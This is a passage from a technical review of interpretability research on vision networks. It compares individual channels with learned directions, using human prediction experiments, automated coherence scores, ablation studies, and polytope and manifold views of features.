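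The random encoder is the more relevant baseline for feature visualisation, because each of its entries is a random direction with a learned threshold. Only about 30% of these entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas fully trained entries averaged 0.90. Some random directions look meaningful, as they do in image networks, but trained entries do so far more often.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on CLIP, a vision transformer, using photographs that activated each entry to different degrees. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than entries from an autoencoder with random weights, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They don't give a count. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

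Another test randomises the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and untrained language models. This is understandable, because an untrained network still passes on a lot of information about its input. An autoencoder could find an entry for a particular word or a patch of a particular colour before the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues still consider the usual scores useful, but they recommend comparing them with random baselines and also measuring how abstract the entries are. An entry for "blue patch" is little evidence of what a network learned in training, even if its picture is clear, while an entry for "roaring face" would be hard to explain without training.

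## Human tests of channels against learned directions

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged by eye whether autoencoder entries gave clearer pictures than raw channels. Such comparisons are less subjective when people are given a task with a right answer, such as predicting which new photographs will activate a target. Anyone who understands what activates the target should be able to do this. Researchers have tested people on channels this way since 2020, and one group has compared channels with learned directions.

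### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies use. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the channel's range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

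The nine images on each side were either photographs or images synthesised with the channel objective. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesised images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthesised image. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't, and channels picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

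Photographs had a built-in advantage because participants always chose between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this but argue that such explanations are meant to show how a network responds to natural images.

Synthesised images are supposed to isolate what causes an activation, so they might do better in a test of causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered part of a photograph with a plain square in one of two places and asked participants which version activated the channel more. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthesised images as references, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image. With no reference images they were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have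 given about 63%.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, most of them channels, from nine networks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. Accuracy was lower with synthesised examples in every network where they tested both. They then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by choosing new photographs that produced less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and came close to chance with synthesised ones. Someone who recognises a channel's strongest examples may therefore have little idea how it responds to other images, which is the gap between the activation claim and the detection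 claim.

None of these experiments compared channels with any other direction. Zimmermann and colleagues say their approach assumes that features lie along single units. They find it somewhat encouraging that people did better than chance, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out other arrangements.

### High accuracy on a mixed channel

The task is not very sensitive to polysemanticity. Suppose 90% of a channel's top images show cats and 10% show cars. A participant who checks whether the new photograph resembles any of the nine references will find no match only if it shows a car and none of the references does, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. Guessing will be right in half of those trials, so the second concept lowers this participant's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

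Other proportions of two concepts lower accuracy even less. With equal numbers of cats and cars, the nine references will almost always include both. A layer full of channels like unit 55 could therefore still produce an accuracy of 80%. Real participants probably look for one thing that all nine images share, so a mixture would confuse them more than this calculation assumes. But two kinds of target whose accuracies differ by only a few percentage points could still differ greatly in how many concepts they mix.

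Participants can also succeed by elimination, without understanding what the channel responds to. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, and one of the two new photographs shows a monkey, the other is probably the right answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the effect by replacing the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little or no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's earlier score of 83% was 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's 80% was 26 points above. Differences in raw accuracy can therefore mislead when elimination is easier for one set of targets than for another.

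### Eighty channels and eighty matched directions

The same group had already compared channels with learned directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a paper they revised in March 2026, selected 80 channels (which they call neurons) from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They gave each channel a matching direction:

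1. They found the 300 photographs that activated the channel most.
2. They recorded the activations of the whole layer on those photographs and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was the strongest of the ten in the largest number of photographs.

They chose the most frequent direction because a random one might have captured only noise. The direction most important to the network's output would have had an unfair advantage, since the channels were selected without regard to importance. By their measure, the directions they kept were about as important to the output as the channels, or slightly more so in VGG16.

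The three experiments recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks and were included in the analysis. Each person completed 40 trials, each with a different target, and the targets were either all channels or all directions. All the images were photographs.

The first experiment used the original task. In the second, the weakly activating photographs came from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from the closest broader category available, which made elimination harder. If the strongly activating photographs showed fish, the weakly activating ones would too where possible, and the participant would have to notice something more specific, such as scales. The third experiment applied the same control to VGG16.

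| Experiment | Accuracy for channels | Accuracy for directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

People did significantly better with directions each time. In the second experiment, they made mistakes in 24% of trials with channels and 15% of trials with directions. The category control lowered accuracy for channels but not for directions, so elimination had probably helped people more with channels.

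The statistical tests compared participants, so they are good evidence that other people would also do better with these directions. They are weaker evidence about other channels and directions, because each network had only 80 pairs.

### Depth and the choice of network

Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of directions increases with depth. In ResNet50, accuracy correlated with depth at 0.35 for directions and 0.09 for channels. In VGG16, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.24. Only the correlations for directions were significant after correcting for multiple tests.

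This is what we would expect if later layers contain rarer features that share channels more often. But finding a significant correlation for one kind of target and not the other doesn't show that the two correlations differ. A rough test of the difference, treating the channels and directions as independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16. Accuracy for channels also didn't fall with depth, although more mixing alone would lower it. Perhaps features in later layers are easier to recognise because they involve whole objects, and this makes up for the mixing.

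The choice of target also affected which network seemed more interpretable. With directions, ResNet50 scored 85.1% and VGG16 scored 81.5%. With channels, they scored 76.2% and 77.1%, which wasn't a significant difference. In an earlier automated version of the task, VGG16's channels scored slightly higher than ResNet50's.

The explanation that Colin and colleagues offer is that ResNet50 has more superposition. As evidence, they measured how concentrated the weights of each direction d were in a layer with p channels:

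(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The index is 1 if all the weight is on one channel and 0 if every channel has the same weight. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer with 256 channels, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on 86 would score 0.45.

The typical direction is therefore far from a single channel in both networks, and the networks differ only slightly. The index also can't distinguish superposition from a simple rotation. The reversal matters whatever its cause, because anyone who ranks networks by how interpretable their channels are may partly be ranking them by how well their features align with the channel axes.

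The 2023 finding that scale brings no improvement has this weakness because it comes from tests of single units. The later study by Colin and colleagues used learned directions in six vision transformers and still found that more capable models were not more interpretable. The four "foundation models" in the study, trained on very large general image collections, had less interpretable directions than a transformer of the same size with ordinary ImageNet training.

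### Directions fitted to a channel's own images

The most serious limitation of the matched comparison is how the directions and their photographs were chosen. Colin and colleagues ranked only 2,900 photographs along each direction: the 2,500 out of 50,000 that activated the matching channel most, and the 400 that activated it least. This excluded any photograph that strongly activated the direction but only moderately activated the channel.

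If the direction for "cat" also responded to fur coats, but no fur coats were among the channel's top 2,500 photographs, participants would see only cats and the direction would seem more selective than it is. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a channel's top images contain a more coherent group that factorisation can pick out, but a weaker test of whether the resulting direction has a single meaning across all images.

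Keeping the most frequent of the ten directions also leaves the less common patterns untested. If 180 of a channel's top 300 photographs show cats and 120 show cars, participants will probably see only the cat direction. The 85% accuracy applies to the main pattern in each channel's images, and other learned directions might be harder to recognise. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations across all kinds of images, and Colin and colleagues leave tests of directions learned that way to future work.

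There was also no comparison with random directions. This matters because dividing almost any varied set of photographs by the similarity of their activations will produce groups that are more alike than the full set. One could take the top 300 photographs for a random direction, factorise the layer's activations on them, and give people the same task. If the resulting directions did as well as those derived from channels, the benefit would come from the factorisation, not from the channels that supplied the photographs. Testing plain random directions would also show whether channels do better than they do, since people have never taken this test on them.

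Elimination may also be a problem. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues concluded that their category control had only partly worked. They didn't measure how well people would have done with uninformative references in each condition. In the later control, that baseline differed by 6.4 points between two networks, which is more than the advantage of directions in the first and third experiments but less than the 8.9-point advantage in the second. The second result, for ResNet50 with similar categories, is therefore the most secure of the three.

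Even with these limitations, three experiments with different participants favoured learned directions, and the stricter test on ResNet50 produced a larger gap than the original test. These results show, more reliably than selected examples could, that a channel's strongest images often mix patterns that people find easier to recognise separately.

### Scoring the similarity of top images

Experiments with people are expensive, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a formula. They scored each target by averaging the similarity between every pair of the five photographs that most activate it, so a target scores high when those photographs look alike. Their main measure of similarity, LPIPS, compares how two images activate a separate network such as AlexNet.

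To check the score, they used the same similarity measure to predict participants' choices in the 2023 experiments. The predictions reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet50 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and were worse in later ones, so they confined their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The human data covered only single units, so this check can't show that the score works equally well for learned directions.

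Directions from k-means clustering scored higher than the layer's 256 channels and higher than directions from principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's directions also scored higher than the channels. The score's units are arbitrary, so it is hard to tell whether a person would notice these differences.

Clustering probably does favour this score by construction. If two activation vectors each have a cosine of c with some direction, the cosine between the two vectors is at least

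2c² − 1.

When c is 0.95, the cosine between the two vectors must be at least 0.81. When c is 0.5, they can be very different. K-means places its centres where many activation vectors lie, so the top images for a cluster can have a high c. A channel's top images usually can't, because most photographs also activate many other channels.

The top images for a cluster therefore tend to have similar activations throughout the layer. In an early layer, activations mostly reflect colours and textures, and images with similar colours and textures also get a high LPIPS score. K-means thus comes close to optimising what the score measures, whereas channels are not defined in a way that does this.

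Several results from Klindt and colleagues fit this explanation. When they had a program take the two-photograph test, the advantage of clusters was largest if the program compared average colours and smaller if it compared category labels. Clusters scored higher than channels even in an untrained network with random weights. They also did better than individual units in brain scans, where each unit was a small cube of tissue containing many neurons. Such a cube would not be expected to stand for one concept, so clustering was almost certain to improve on it.

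The advantage isn't entirely circular, because LPIPS uses a different network from the one under study, and the clusters also did better on category labels, which the clustering algorithm didn't use. Directions whose top images look alike are also useful to someone who wants a readable target. But the score measures how alike a few photographs are, so a method that groups similar photographs will do well on it whether or not those groups function as units in the network.

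Klindt and colleagues also scored the sum of every pair of channels in the layer, without clustering. Most sums scored lower than the better channel of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. With 32,640 pairs, some high scores would arise by chance, so the best examples are less informative than the overall distribution. Adding another channel helped least when a channel was already highly coherent. This fits a layer in which some features have a dedicated channel and others are spread over several.

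### Automated measures that disagree

A formula can replace human judgements only if its scores agree with them, and preferably with the scores of other formulas. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues compared several such formulas on 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision transformer and image collection.

One measure was an automated explanation score. A language model first infers an entry's concept from captions. It then reads captions of patches from ten new images, five that strongly activate the entry and five random ones, and predicts how strongly each patch activates the entry. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so an entry scores well if a short description is enough to predict where it is active.

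The explanation score didn't correlate strongly with any of the others, including the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike an entry's images are. The combination with the best explanation score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, while the one with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) had an explanation score of 0.16. Three pairs of measures did correlate strongly, all involving the autoencoder's sparsity and geometry, but two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what theory predicts.

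The correlations are between averages for whole autoencoders, so the measures could still agree on which entries within one autoencoder are clearest. But it would be risky to call one kind of target better based on its average on a single measure. Chiaburu and colleagues didn't score any channels, so their results can't show whether directions are better than channels, but they do give reason to be cautious about automated evidence that directions are better.

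They checked the explanation score with 16 people, who described two entries and then predicted their activations in new images. Across 14 images, people's scores and the language model's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or very strong. Most people could name each entry's concept ("branches" and "water"), so the check can't establish whether the score separates clear entries from obscure ones.

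The language model also predicted activations better than the participants. Its average score was 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for people. An automated score may therefore overstate how much a person would learn from the same material.

People's confidence is not a reliable measure of how well they understand a learned direction. When Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe learned directions in six transformers, participants were on average most confident about those from DINOv2. But DINOv2 ranked last on how well people could point to the relevant part of a new photograph and on how closely their descriptions agreed.

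### Synthesised images of each target

Nearly all of this evidence concerns photographs. The experiment that compared channels with directions used no synthesised images, and those that tested synthesised images separately used single channels. The 2026 study of transformers showed people a synthesised image for each learned direction, but always with nine photographs and heatmaps marking the active regions, so we can't tell how much the synthesised image contributed. The main study also had no channels for comparison.

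The advantage of directions might carry over to synthesised images. If a channel responds to cats and cars, a set of nine varied images will contain both, much like its top photographs, while a set for a good cat direction would contain no cars. But if a researcher makes only one image per target, the channel's image may also show just a cat, and could look as clear as the direction's. A test with one image per target could therefore find no difference where a test with nine would find a large one.

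Better accuracy with a direction's photographs also does not guarantee better accuracy with its synthesised images. Even if the top photographs for the cat direction show only cats, the optimiser may add cars to the synthesised images, because cars activate one of the same channels.

A direct test would use the 80 matched pairs and divide participants into four groups, who would see either photographs or synthesised images for either channels or directions. The regularisation would have to be the same for both kinds of target. It would also help to choose some of the new photographs from moderate activations. In 2023, people who used synthesised images of channels did little better than chance on such photographs, so a better target could raise their scores considerably.

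## Whether the visualised target matters to the network

A channel can produce a clear visualisation even if the network never uses it. Geirhos and colleagues looked for silent channels, which stay at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. They found 156 in ResNet-50 (0.69% of its channels), 433 in ResNet-152 and none in InceptionV1. When they visualised five silent and five active channels from one layer of ResNet-50, the two sets of pictures were not obviously different.

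An active channel's picture can also reveal little about the channel's role. The picture depends only on the layers before the channel, so it would stay the same if we cut every connection that leaves the channel. Geirhos and colleagues cite a neuroscience model from 1988 in which some units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

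### Removing channels from a classifier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested whether a network uses its channels by setting them to zero one at a time. In one network, a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, removing a channel whose top images showed beds lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

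Overall accuracy hides such effects because it averages over so many classes. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, but a loss of that size in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes to choose from, the worst-hit class will show some loss by chance, so Zhou and colleagues needed a baseline. They rotated the layer's axes at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removes a random direction u from the activations h:

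h − (u·h)u.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a channel damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The comparison is fair in one respect, because removing channels doesn't remove more activity in total. For any set of perpendicular axes, the squared amounts removed along all the axes add up to the squared length of h. Removing channels does more concentrated damage, as we would expect if particular classes rely on particular channels.

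Training can spread this reliance across more channels. When Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's channels at each step, each class depended less on any single channel. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable channels. Overall accuracy fell by only two points, so a network can do nearly as well without such specialised channels.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They first ranked the 512 channels by how much each one's removal hurt a class on the training images, then tested the groups on other images. For "ski resort", the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just those four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes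 from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger groups gave these results:

| Channels left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held across the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

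These results are strong evidence that the network uses the channels, but they don't show that each channel has a single meaning. If a cat classifier and a car classifier both relied on unit 55, removing it would hurt both. The results also don't show that channels are the best units of analysis, since the 20 channels could carry a smaller number of directions that matter more than any channel alone. However, Bau and colleagues found that channels important to many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than channels important to one class or none.

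### Removing channels from an image generator

Interventions are easier to interpret in a generator because we can see what changes in the image. Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and removed the 20 channels that best matched trees. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

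Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other channels must contribute to trees too. A channel's effect also depends on its surroundings. Switching on 20 door channels added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or sky. A picture of a door alone would not show this restriction, which comes from how later layers combine the door channels with everything else.

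### Do learned directions matter as much?

Colin and colleagues estimated that their learned directions matter to the output about as much as the matched channels. For each target, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation, using the 300 images that activated the target most. They didn't test the estimate by removing directions or channels from the network.

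In ResNet50, directions and their matching channels differed in influence by an average of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). In VGG16, the directions had slightly more influence, by about four tenths of a standard deviation. The directions that people found easier to recognise therefore matter to both networks.

The measure only estimates the effect of removing the target. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(h − 5) and the target's activation h is 6. The gradient is 1, so the measure gives 6, but removing the target lowers the later unit's output only from 1 to 0. Some similarity in influence is also to be expected, because each direction was fitted to activations from its channel's own top images and probably gives that channel substantial weight. A better test would be to remove each channel and each matched direction in turn, with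 random directions as a baseline.

### Splitting a channel by swapping patches

If a channel responds to two things, we can also ask whether each of them activates it by itself. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) collected the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in two late stages of ResNet-50. They used CLIP to turn each patch into a vector, grouped the vectors into two to five clusters, and scored the channel by how distinct the clusters were.

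They then chose ten high-scoring channels and replaced the patch that activated the channel most in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the channel's activation by an average of 0.15, relative to its typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it.

Gupta and Kumar take this as causal evidence for the clusters. But a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both of its clusters, since both consist of patches that activated it strongly in their original images. The drop suggests that a patch from the other cluster activates the channel less in its new surroundings, so the channel may depend on context as well as on the patch. The experiment also measures only the channel's own activation, so it can help show what the channel detects but not whether later layers use either pattern.

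The scoring also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar rotated the patch vectors at random to estimate how distinct the clusters would be by chance. Rotation preserves every distance between the vectors, and the cluster score depends only on those distances, so the rotated data should score the same as the original apart from randomness in the clustering. Yet they report that the score perfectly separated real channels in the last stage from the rotated baseline. The ranking of channels is also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches per channel correlated at only about 0.42 with those based on 50. The study proposes a useful kind of test, but its results are weak evidence that channels divide into separate working parts.

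### Pictures that differ from normal behaviour

A target can matter to the network even when its synthesised picture shows something irrelevant. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by altering InceptionV1 so that each output unit produced the picture of a different class, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made all 512 channels of one ResNet-50 layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

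This is possible because synthesised images are so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently. A simple classifier told them apart more than 99% of the time. Ordinary networks have not been altered in this way, but the comparison of activations in InceptionV1 showed that they too process the two kinds of image differently through most of their layers.

Choosing another target doesn't avoid the problem. If a synthesised image activates some channels in an unusual way, it distorts the score of any direction that includes those channels. For example, a random direction gives some weight to silent channels, so the optimiser can raise the score by activating them. Non-negative factorisation gives them no weight, because they are zero in all the data it reconstructs. A sparse autoencoder's encoder may still respond to them, since its weights on a channel that is always zero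 receive no training signal and can stay near their random starting values.

Some targets may still be more trustworthy than others. Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of optimisation. In an earlier experiment, people had tended to predict a unit's response better when its gradient changed direction less (a correlation of −0.36). The researchers call this very preliminary evidence that units with simpler responses are easier to interpret.

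### Regions of activation space

So far, the alternatives to a channel have all been directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. The definition does not specify whether the structure is a direction or some other shape.

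Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* for regions of activation space as the unit of analysis. In a ReLU network, each unit after the chosen layer is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant. Each pattern of on and off units therefore corresponds to a region with flat sides, called a polytope.

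The same direction can have different effects in different regions. Suppose a later unit detects long fur by computing ReLU(fur − 4). Our furry patch at (3, 1) leaves it off, but doubling the activations to (6, 2) turns it on without changing their direction. Similarly, when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

They tested three predictions:

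- **Small regions should have a single meaning.** Most clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 did. This is weak support for polytopes, because similar images tend to have similar activations whatever the network does with them.
- **Boundaries should separate concepts.** For pairs of images, they counted the units that switched between the two and divided by the distance between the activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but grew towards the output, and they did not find it in an untrained network.
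- **The network's answer should change where boundaries are dense.** This was only partly true. As they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries.

Black and colleagues also concede that the directions they found with non-negative factorisation seemed largely monosemantic in both networks. The networks apparently process those directions in much the same way across many regions and, if so, the simpler description leaves out little.

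To visualise a region, we would need an image whose activations fall inside it. Let a_i be the value of later unit i before its ReLU, and let s_i be 1 if the unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. We could then minimise

Σ_i max(0, −s_i a_i(x)),

which reaches zero once no unit is on the wrong side. Every image inside the region scores equally well, so no single picture represents it best. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of units, so a researcher would have to group them first.

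*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and a few local directions. A natural way to visualise a cluster would be to minimise the distance to its centre, then make further pictures for steps along its local directions.

### Curved and multi-dimensional features

A region may be a poor description when several concepts occur together. If one cluster stands for cats and another for cars, the activation for a cat on a car lies in neither. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an activation is instead a sum of a few points, each from its own low-dimensional curve or surface (a manifold).

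All orientations of a curve would then belong to one feature, though an autoencoder might divide them among eight or sixteen entries. If a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ), that feature is a circle.

Fel and colleagues built an autoencoder that groups its directions into blocks and keeps only the few blocks with the largest activations. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas each of the known curve channels and Gorton's autoencoder entries covered a narrow range of orientations. The block had 16 dimensions, but three periodic patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of its variation.

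They also trained blocks on DINOv3, a vision transformer, and estimated how many bits it would take to transmit the activations to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions needed fewer bits than single directions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. These results are good evidence that the activations have structure that a list of separate directions describes inefficiently, but weaker evidence that every block is one concept, because a block could also collect several simple features that often occur together.

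Evidence that networks use such shapes comes mainly from other kinds of model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model tracks a character count. The count lies on a rippled curve that many attention heads build together and later steps transform. The paper notes that separate features can sometimes describe the same computation, but they split it into many small pieces.

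*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving along an activation curve with moving straight across it. On our circle, the straight path from a curve at 0 degrees to one at 180 degrees passes through (0, 0), which represents no curve, while the path around the circle passes through a curve at 90 degrees. In an encoder that represents positions, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with the corresponding distances in behaviour, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. That encoder's activation curve folds back on itself, so the contrast may be smaller for simpler shapes.

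Visualising a manifold requires two kinds of objective. To ask whether the feature is present at all, we can maximise the length of the activations within its block. On the circle, this gives the same score to every orientation, so the starting noise would decide which curve appears. To see a particular orientation θ₀, we can maximise

cos θ₀ · h₁ + sin θ₀ · h₂,

which is an ordinary direction. Single directions can therefore give perfectly good pictures of points on a circle, though not the information that the pictures belong together.

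Visualisations that maximise activation along a direction fail for points that are not at an extreme, such as short fur on an axis that runs from bare skin to long fur. To visualise such a point, we would have to minimise the distance to it. Fel and colleagues made pictures for chosen points in one DINOv3 block, and the pictures changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Photographs that activated the same parts of the block showed the same two vegetables.

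### The reply from defenders of directions

A circle in activation space doesn't prove that the network has a circular feature. Shi and colleagues describe how Prieto and others produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. If each of the twelve hours on a clock had its own feature, and neighbouring hours often occurred together, compressing those features into two dimensions could arrange them in a ring.

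Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend directions more generally. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, and that inputs combine these directions in varied enough ways. They prove that any smaller set that describes all the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. If the assumptions hold, the original directions are, in a strong sense, the right ones.

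The theory also predicts that a small autoencoder should find the most common directions and that larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that represent text as vectors. About 70% of the entries in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger autoencoder, the largest of which had 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

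This is hard to explain if most entries are arbitrary slices of curves, since a larger autoencoder could slice them differently. But the remaining 30% could still include curved features, and vision models may have more of them than text models. Finding the same entry repeatedly also doesn't establish that the network uses it.

The two views are partly compatible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that groups of entries can capture a manifold, though single entries don't. It recovers known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias by looking for entries with related activity.

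### Circuits that read a layer differently

Different circuits (groups of connected units that carry out part of the computation) could use different descriptions of the same activations, though both sides usually assume that one description will suit the whole layer.

Suppose a layer has one direction for size and another for furriness, and a bear produces the activation (0.8, 0.6). One circuit stores facts about bears and reads the direction (0.8, 0.6). Another computes whether something fits through a door and reads only size. We can describe the activation as one unit of "bear", or as 0.8 of size and 0.6 of furriness. The network uses all three directions, but adding them together with the values that the circuits read gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the actual activation.

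It is reasonable to describe the layer with size and furriness as the real features and a bear as a combination of them, but this makes the bear circuit look complicated, especially with fifty attributes instead of two. Describing everything in terms of animals complicates the door circuit instead, because it would then need a connection to every animal.

This case rests mostly on thought experiments, although the curve channels in InceptionV1 hint at something similar. Some respond to a curve and to the same curve turned 180 degrees, while others respond to only one of the two. Fel and colleagues suggest that the first kind uses the pattern that repeats twice per turn. If so, different channels use different parts of the same curve feature.

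To visualise what a circuit reads from a layer, we would maximise w·h, where h is the layer's activations and w is the weights the circuit applies to them. If the circuit is a single channel in the next layer that looks at one position and has no other inputs, this is the same as maximising that channel before its ReLU, apart from a constant. A picture of a later channel is therefore also a picture of a direction in the previous layer that we know the network reads. However, that channel may be polysemantic, and whether its output matters depends on the layers that follow.
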